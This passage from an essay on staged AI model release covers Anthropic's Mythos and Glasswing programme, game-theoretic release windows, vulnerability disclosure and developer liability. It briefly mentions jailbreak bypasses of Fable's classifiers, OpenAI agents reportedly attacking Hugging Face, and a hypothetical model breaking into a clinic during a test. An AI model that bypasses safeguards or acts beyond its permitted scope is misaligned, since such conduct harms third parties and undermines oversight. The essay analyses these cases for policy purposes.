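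The plan's main weakness was that OpenAI couldn't stop others from replicating the model. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. From then on, withholding OpenAI's weights delayed only people who didn't know about the substitute or found it inadequate.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community about GPT-2 and later attempts to restrict how researchers share their work. He concluded that such restrictions are precarious in a scientific field where people routinely publish what they build. A developer that releases smaller versions of a model first needs either its rivals' cooperation or a lead long enough to do without it.

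### Mythos and Fable, staged by users and capability

Seven years later, Anthropic staged a release first by user and then by capability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its unreleased model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

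Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and a public report within 90 days, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of similar ability eventually, after developing stronger safeguards and testing them on a less dangerous model.

The early users found many flaws. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes an announcement by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after searching it with an early version of Mythos. An earlier search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The searches may have differed in effort and scope, so these figures don't measure how much better Mythos is. But the 271 fixes are a real benefit, and Mozilla made them before the public had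 a model of this class.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newer model, Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for the public. Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that looked for dangerous requests and passed them to an older model. The classifiers covered cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to train an imitation on Fable's answers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the limits on Fable's users unprecedented.

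Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It admitted making them overly broad so that it could release the model sooner. It also began storing all traffic to models of this class for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests. This reduced the privacy of every business customer, including those with no interest in cyber work.

In October, Anthropic divided access further. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocks on cyber work than ordinary customers face. Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access.

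### Who comes first

It makes sense to give early access first to the people who write widely used software, because they can protect the most people before attackers catch up. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. A fix from wolfSSL's maintainers can protect every device that installs it, while a technician at a clinic can protect only that clinic.

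Early users must also be able to fix the flaws they find. Companies that scan their own code can usually fix flaws faster than outsiders who report each one to volunteers. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model already available to the public. Giving a company early access to a better model may achieve less than helping an overworked volunteer apply fixes that existing models have suggested.

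Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the second group of organisations to receive access. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covered more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water and health care, sectors barely represented in the first group. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

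This approach favours large organisations. Every partner that Anthropic named in April was based in the United States, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to its models. There were good reasons to include these partners, whose software runs much of the world's computing. But outsiders can't rule out favouritism unless they know who else asked to join and why Anthropic turned them down. A developer should publish its criteria before choosing partners, and let someone with no commercial interest review the refusals. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind.

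Commentators also disagree about the company's motives. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

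Independent evidence supports parts of both views. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That shows unusual ability to carry out an attack, though Schneier's claim was about finding flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his count against the ledger.

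Anthropic gained publicity and paying customers from Glasswing, but the restriction may still have been right. A reviewer can judge it better by asking whether the partners repaired important flaws that they would otherwise have left open when attackers got a comparable tool. Mozilla's repairs are a good example. A count of unrepaired flaws is much weaker evidence.

### The deadline for a single flaw

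Security researchers have long faced a similar question about timing when they find a software flaw. Publishing it at once also informs attackers, but if researchers tell only the software's maker, the maker may postpone the repair indefinitely. Under coordinated disclosure, they therefore tell the maker privately and set a date for publishing the details.

Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice in 2008, and *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. A coordinator sets the deadline for publishing a software flaw, and the maker decides when to supply a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before they can protect themselves, while permanent secrecy removes the pressure on the maker. The best deadline therefore gives the maker enough time to finish a patch while still pressing it to start.

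The industry settled on waiting about 90 days before publishing the details of a software vulnerability. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software and in private software it has permission to examine. Anthropic publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch.

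Landolt and colleagues cite an older study in which Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. Disclosure works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker can patch it before they rediscover it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out from it what was wrong. AI weakens all of these conditions. According to Landolt and colleagues, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack and now need hours.

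A deadline for releasing a model also affects different people than a researcher's deadline for disclosing a software flaw. A software maker that misses the researcher's deadline exposes its own users to one more known flaw. If early users of a model waste their head start, attackers get a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software, including that of people who never had early access. The deadline may still encourage early users to work quickly, but much of the harm falls on others if they don't.

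### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues apply the idea of a deadline to the model itself. They treat the release decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it. The developer moves first by choosing how many weeks the defender will have the new model before the attacker gets it. The developer can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both.

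The defender and the attacker then play for 48 weekly rounds, each making one move per round on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from a patch the defender has sent out. Each attempt's probability of success depends on which model the player has. If an attempt fails, the player can try again the next week.

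| Step | Weekly chance of success with Opus 4.6 | Weekly chance of success with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an attack | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work out an attack from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These chances show why giving both sides a better model can hurt the defender. A step with a weekly chance of success of 0.25 takes four weeks on average. If both sides have Opus 4.6 and work on a single flaw, the attacker needs about 11.7 weeks to find it and write an attack. The defender needs about 13.2 weeks to get a patch out, including one week to distribute it, so the attacker is ready about a week and a half earlier. If both have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7.1 weeks and the defender 10.2, so the attacker's lead doubles to about three weeks. But if only the defender has Mythos Preview,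 the patch goes out a week and a half before the attack is ready.

Even then the defender isn't safe, because users install patches gradually. Landolt and colleagues assume that about 11% of all users install the patch each week, so everyone is protected after nine weeks. This matches an industry average of 63 days for repairing a flaw. For every week in which the attacker uses a finished attack, the defender suffers one unit of damage multiplied by the share of users still unprotected.

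Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last week, calculating each player's best move given what would follow. They do this for every possible window, then subtract a penalty of 0.05 from the defender's result for each week the developer keeps the model from the attacker. The developer chooses the window with the highest total.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best early-access window for the defender is 24 rounds, or about 24 weeks. Compared with releasing the model to both sides at once, this lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27, or by about a fifth. The defender gains 3.48 units but loses 1.2 of them by waiting. With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks.

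The length of the window is much less certain than the case for having one. The chances in the table came from a panel of five experts simulated by the language model GPT-5.1, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The panel converted published test results into weekly chances, which nobody has checked against real attackers and defenders. The loss from waiting is also an assumption, and a larger loss shortens the window.

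Landolt and colleagues tested how much the panel's disagreements mattered by drawing 150 sets of probabilities from the range of its answers, this time modelling a single flaw. A defender-first window was best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview, and in at least 80% for each earlier step between models. The panel's five members were characters played by the same model and may share the same mistakes, so these results are less reassuring than they look. Landolt and colleagues claim only to have identified a good strategy, not a precise duration.

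Anthropic's actual interval, from 7 April to 9 June, was 63 days. (That it equals the average repair time is a coincidence.) It is well short of 168 days, but near the lower end of the range for a single flaw, where the middle 80% of the draws gave windows of 9 to 15 weeks. The comparison is loose for several reasons:

- Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so their head start was longer than 63 days.
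- The organisations invited on 2 June had at most a week.
- The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers were supposed to block cyberattacks, while attackers in the game get the whole model.
- The partners faced thousands of flaws, and the defender in the game faces two.

The 63 days don't show that Anthropic released too early, because the game leaves out safeguards, which mattered more to the outcome than the number of weeks. Defenders kept their advantage after 9 June if Anthropic's safeguards worked, but if the safeguards failed, the window was shorter than the optimal length in the game.

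### The chance that defenders finish first

The game also assumes that the attacker can't get an equivalent model until the developer releases its own. Commey drops this assumption. A window succeeds, in Commey's terms, if a selected defender puts its protection in place before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of success is:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

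Here μ is the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender would finish first given unlimited time. The bracketed term is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so a defender needs about five months on average, and λ is 0.95, as before. For a one-year window, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725, and the part in brackets is 0.968. The chance of success is about 70%. If defenders deploy at a rate of only 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, it falls to 11%. The same formula gives these results for other windows:

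| Length of the window | Deployment rate 2.5, adversary rate 0.95 | Deployment rate 0.5, adversary rate 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 33% | 6% |
| 168 days | 58% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No end | 72% | 11% |

More time before public release helps a great deal at first if defenders are quick, but hardly at all if they are slow and adversaries are fast. In the slow case, paying engineers to install patches would do more good than delaying the release. With a one-year window, doubling the deployment rate from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of success from 11% to about 20%, while extending the window indefinitely at the original rate leaves it at 11%.

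Commey's rates are illustrative, like the chances in Landolt and colleagues' game. Commey's full calculation, which also counts the wider costs and benefits of release, gives a best baseline window of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Two carefully built models thus give windows ranging from 12 weeks to almost two years. A developer can use the models to decide what to measure, but not to set a date.

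### Opening the next stage and going back

A developer can justify widening access by showing either that defenders have repaired enough flaws that the model would do less harm in attackers' hands, or that safeguards keep attackers from using its dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on safeguards when it released Fable 5. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

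Some evidence supported the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards for any request. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. A bypass found by Amazon's researchers then led to the government order that took Fable offline three days after its launch.

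The timing is harder to explain. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards for such a model, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from that view to a public launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had initially considered the model too dangerous to release.

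The engineers may have finished their tests that week, or the earlier statements may have lagged behind their work. In neither statement did Anthropic say what result would count as strong enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a standard or the standard moved. A developer can avoid this doubt by writing down the conditions for each stage before the first one begins. An invented plan for a hosted model that finds software flaws might look like this:

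| Who has the model | What opens the next stage | What sends the process back |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of widely used software | They have patched most of the serious flaws they learned of at least 90 days ago | A partner shares its access |
| Hospitals, utilities and their suppliers | Most have installed those patches, and outside testers can't easily bypass the public safeguards | An intruder uses a partner's account |
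| The public, with safeguards | Monitoring that would probably have caught serious misuse has found little | A bypass gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere |

The plan's 90 days matter because a developer that keeps looking for flaws will keep finding them. If the condition covered every flaw reported so far, the newest reports would always hold up the release. Commey similarly recommends tying each stage to tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise deploy a repair.

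Commey also suggests reopening the decision when a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, when the cost of running such models falls sharply, when users remove the safeguards, or when defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. If users are removing the safeguards, the developer may need to narrow access. But if a rival has published an equivalent model, attackers no longer need the developer's, so the developer should give the remaining defenders access sooner.

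Before a developer moves a hosted model back to an earlier release stage, defenders need to know whether they will keep access when the public loses it. OpenAI couldn't have moved GPT-2 back, because it published weights at every stage.

### How staging fails

**Leaks.** A defender-first window ends early if a partner passes the model on or if the weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did. Each partner the developer adds protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If, as a hypothetical, each partner had an independent 1% chance a year of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

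Commey's formula leaves out leaks by selected partners, but a reviewer can add them to the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, adding 0.5 leaks a year raises that rate from 0.95 to 1.45 and lowers the chance of a successful one-year window from 70% to 62%. On these figures, leaks reduce the chance of success less than slow deployment does.

**Slow patching.** Finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, gives Anthropic's figures for open-source software. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. The share patched had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about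 1,500 to almost 4,500.

These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Some reports are recent, some may be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Garrity's figure of 0.8%, from late summer, is even less informative, because he divided the repaired flaws by everything the models had flagged, most of which no person had checked. He also found that the ledger listed 202 repaired flaws while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. A developer can't use patching to decide when to open the next stage if its own records give different counts of repaired flaws.

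Faster reporting wouldn't solve the problem, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and many maintainers are volunteers who already receive a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Sending them many more can do harm if the few important ones get lost. For its window to succeed, a developer may have to pay people to check the reports, write the patches and help users install them.

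Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme could reach the rest only through the software they use. If a clinic depends on three suppliers, and each has an independent 70% chance of protecting its product in time, the chance that all three succeed is about 34%. Even then, the clinic's technician still has to install the patches. A developer that reports how many partners succeeded may therefore greatly overstate how many people are safe.

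A fixed release date is easy to announce and helps defenders plan, but it can arrive before the flaws are fixed, and investors and customers will still expect the launch. Without a date, a stage can continue indefinitely, because early users who profit from exclusive access have little reason to say they have finished, and a cautious developer can always ask for one more test. A review date is a better compromise. On that date, the developer publishes the results for each condition and either opens the next stage or explains what is missing, who will supply it and when it will decide again.

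## Deciding who answers for harm after release

Even a careful staged release won't prevent every misuse. Suppose the extortionist gets past the safeguards, breaks into the clinic and injures Anna. He is guilty, but she may also want the developer to answer for it. A developer that expects to pay for such injuries may think differently about releasing the model.

### When a user's choice relieves the developer

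In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that people usually trace a harm back no further than whoever caused it freely, deliberately and knowing the facts. A shop that sells a kitchen knife doesn't answer for a stabbing its customer commits a year later. This also protects honest customers, because a shop that had to answer for everything its customers did would have to watch them all.

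But if the customer was shouting threats as he paid, the shopkeeper shares the blame because he could foresee the crime, even though the customer chose just as freely. A developer can always foresee that somebody will misuse a powerful model, as a carmaker can foresee accidents, and this general knowledge obliges it to build in reasonable safeguards. If it learns that a particular customer is planning to attack a clinic, it has to act against him.

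How easily the developer could have prevented the harm also matters. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A developer that already has a working safeguard can hardly argue that the harm was too difficult to prevent.

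A developer stays responsible for a model for as long as it controls access to it. The shopkeeper can't take the knife back, but a developer that hosts a model can cut off a customer at any moment, so it is choosing to serve him every day that it continues. Profit matters less than control. Earning money from a customer doesn't make a company the cause of his crime, and a volunteer who gives away dangerous weights is no less responsible for them than a company that sells them. But a company that profits from a risk can fairly be expected to pay for safeguards and repairs, so that Anna isn't left to bear the losses.

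### Complicity and many hands

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat people as complicit when they contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. This differs from merely being a cause. A railway that carries a robber to the bank helps cause the robbery, but it isn't complicit if it had no reason to suspect him. A lookout who never has to raise the alarm may make no difference to the robbery, but he is complicit because the robbers might have needed him.

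A developer's complicity depends on what it knew and on whether its help could have been essential. A developer that knowingly serves an extortionist therefore can't clear itself by showing that he would otherwise have bought a rival's model.

Lepora and Goodin judge an accomplice more harshly the worse the crime is, the more freely and knowingly the accomplice contributed, and the more the contribution mattered. Sharing the criminal's purpose makes the accomplice more blameworthy still, but developers rarely share it. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. The killers took some of the aid, but leaving would have abandoned hungry people. Similarly, releasing a model can be right overall even if it contributes to some crimes, but the developer still owes something to the victims.

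In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a further difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Anna's injury involves the extortionist, the developer, the supplier that left a flaw in its software, and perhaps a clinic manager who postponed an update. Inside the developer, a researcher noticed the danger, a manager accepted the test results and a board approved the launch, and each can say that their part was small.

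Thompson's answer was to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and what they could have done. One person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. A board member who read the researcher's warning and voted for the launch anyway can't excuse herself by pointing to eight colleagues who did the same. Anna can recover her losses only once, so the people responsible may have to split the compensation, but splitting it doesn't reduce anyone's blame.

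### Three cases

A developer that hosts a model is responsible for having reasonable safeguards and monitoring, even before it notices anyone misusing the model. Suppose its monitoring flags an extortionist's account on Monday, an investigator confirms on Tuesday that he is preparing an attack, and the developer still hasn't closed the account when he attacks on Friday. The developer has been knowingly helping him since Tuesday. Monday's flag alone is much weaker evidence, because most flagged users may be innocent, but it obliges the developer to investigate promptly.

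The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, accuse OpenAI of a similar failure. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claims that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that the company could have flagged the conversation or restricted his use. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, foreseeability, ease of prevention and control all count against the company, and his youth weakens any claim that he chose freely.

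Open weights put more people between the developer and the victim. Suppose a second company downloads the model, removes its safeguards and offers it as an "unrestricted" assistant, which an extortionist then uses. The second company is more to blame than the original developer, because it deliberately removed the safeguards and advertised that it had. By then the original developer can't stop the second company or the extortionist, so nobody should blame it for failing to. It still has to answer for its decision to publish the weights, judged by what it knew at the time.

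If a developer's own tests showed that experts could easily turn its model into a dangerous tool, a later modification by another company was foreseeable and does very little to excuse the developer. The developer chose to give up control of the model, so it can't treat the loss of control as bad luck. It is less responsible if the other company added the dangerous ability itself, for example by training the model on a private collection of attack code.

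In the third case, the model breaks into the clinic by itself during a test of a customer's own network. No person committed the wrong, so the developer can't be an accomplice and has to answer directly for what it built. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do and it seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't predict or control.

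Part of that gap closes once someone chooses to run a machine they know is unpredictable. A developer in late 2026 can't call this kind of break-in unimaginable, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The customer shares responsibility if it ignored a clear warning or gave the model passwords the model didn't need. If the customer followed the instructions, most of the responsibility stays with the developer, which chose how to train, test and limit the model.

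### What a victim has to prove

Courts can't award compensation on moral responsibility alone. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and injured her as a result.

Causation has two parts. First, Anna usually has to show that she would not have been injured if the developer had taken proper care. The developer will reply that the extortionist could have used another model. That may be true, but the developer needs evidence that he would have used one and that it would have been capable enough for the extortion. Second, Anna has to show that her injury was the kind of harm whose risk made the developer's conduct careless.

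A crime by somebody else doesn't automatically defeat her claim. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger of reckless driving. Similarly, if the foreseeable danger of a model is that criminals will use it to break into clinics, the developer isn't excused just because a criminal carried out the break-in.

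OpenAI is contesting claims of this kind over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about factual information is stronger for facts available in any public library than for attack code that a model writes for a specific target.

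Victims can also sue under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The victim therefore has to prove a defect rather than carelessness. The defect may be a manufacturing error, a flawed design or a failure to warn. The Raines rely partly on this rule. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

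American courts have traditionally applied product liability to tangible goods rather than services or ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book weren't a product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't a product either. But victims can sometimes win without settling whether something is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

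If Anna can't find out whose model the extortionist used, she may have nobody to sue. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed women who had been injured by a drug their mothers took to sue several manufacturers and collect from each in proportion to its market share. Those companies had all made the drug to the same formula, but AI models differ in abilities and safeguards, so a court would probably hesitate to treat them as interchangeable.

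### When a developer has to help

Ben's position is much worse, because common-law courts recognise no general duty to rescue strangers. In most American states, a good swimmer can watch a stranger drown without being liable to the family. By the same rule, a developer that never offered its defensive model to Ben's clinic owes him nothing, even if it could easily have helped. Several European countries do require easy rescues, but their laws mainly concern a person facing an immediate emergency, not a company deciding whether to launch a product.

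The common-law rule has exceptions that could apply to withholding a model. Someone whose conduct has created a danger may have to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the original conduct was innocent. If criminals learned to exploit a flaw from a developer's old model, the developer could have a legal duty to warn the clinics or supply a patch, though a court would be unlikely to order it to release a new model.

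A person who undertakes to help must do so with reasonable care. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark and a vessel ran aground. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them it was out. A developer that enrols hospitals in a defensive programme and then cuts them off without notice could face the same argument and contract claims.

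Finally, some relationships create a duty to protect. California's Supreme Court held in the *Tarasoff* case (1976) that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects this standard in cases over a mass shooting in Canada. Unlike an AI company, a therapist has professional training and only a few dozen patients. Still, a company that has read a credible threat and can identify the person who made it has some of the knowledge on which the therapist's duty rests. A broader duty to report every alarming sentence would expose many innocent users to the police.

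### The Hand formula

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the loss P multiplied by its size L:

B < P × L

Suppose a precaution costing $20 million would remove a 0.5% chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so omitting the precaution looks negligent. But few precautions remove a danger completely. If this one only cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, and a reasonable developer could leave it out.

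This sum leaves out people who would have gained from the release. Suppose the precaution is a three-month delay and the $20 million is the developer's lost sales. If the delay also exposes clinics to $40 million of damage that the model would have prevented, its full cost is $60 million, more than the $50 million it saves. Judges can consider the social value of risky conduct, so the developer could raise the clinics' losses in its defence. The jury would then have to weigh patients nobody can name against an injured woman in the courtroom.

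A developer's private calculation can also go wrong in the other direction, because the developer pays only for harm that victims can prove. If victims could trace only 36% of the loss to the model, as in the earlier example about break-ins, the developer's expected bill would be $18 million, and it would save money by omitting the $20 million precaution. A developer with total assets of $1 billion would have even less reason to take the precaution. It couldn't pay more than that, so its expected bill would be at most $5 million.

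### The chatbot cases

The best-known American cases concern chatbots and self-harm. They offer little guidance on cyberattacks, but they are testing whether an AI company can be liable at all for harm that follows a conversation with its chatbot.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against his dependence on a chatbot and didn't respond adequately when he spoke of harming himself. The Los Angeles Times article *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that Google denied any role in designing or managing the model.

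In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She allowed the product liability claims that concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the company had caused the death.

The parties then settled without a verdict on who was responsible. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported in January that the settlement covered Garcia's case and four others, and that the terms weren't available. It still needed final documents and court approval, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars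 Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that Character.AI was bankrupt, so future claimants may collect little from the company even if they win.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still undecided. The Raines filed it in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. OpenAI has said it takes safety seriously, and it has introduced parental controls.

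On 3 February 2026, a judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with similar cases, according to the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order lets one court manage the cases together but does not decide fault. National Law Review counts twelve cases and summarises an allegation that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the company's legal responsibility as an open question.

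Governments have sued too. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks. A developer can therefore increase its legal risk by promising more safety than its tests support.

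### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, establishes that software is a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. It treats AI developers as manufacturers. Member states must apply it to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume either one once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer doesn't owe the injured person any less if a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the damage. But the manufacturer is liable only if the model was defective, and misuse alone doesn't make a model defective if it is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

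A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after sale can be liable for defects that arise later. Ordinarily it can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer of a hosted model could therefore be liable in 2028 for failing to fix a weakness that nobody had exploited in 2027.

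Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies an open-weight model outside the original developer's control and then supplies it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The original developer can still be liable for defects that existed when it published the weights. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could protect a university group but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

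Anna could claim for her injury under these rules, including medically recognised psychological harm, but the clinic couldn't claim for its lost income. Ben couldn't use the directive against a developer that withheld its model, because the directive covers harm from products on the market.

### Suits over the pace of development

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building self-improving AI and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on these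 claims when Bot Mutiny published its account on 13 November.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies have created a public nuisance. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 in a case brought by a doctors' association against the insurer Aetna. That could allow them to sue, but they would still have to prove unlawful conduct.

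Supporters of a court-ordered freeze quote the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements help show that the companies foresaw danger, but not that a particular model is defective or that a freeze would reduce the danger, especially if developers elsewhere carried on. A freeze could prevent injuries that no payment would repair, including those from internal use. It would also affect people outside the case, such as clinics that would have used the next model, and a judge would have to decide on their behalf.

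According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida has made a narrower request for a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November.

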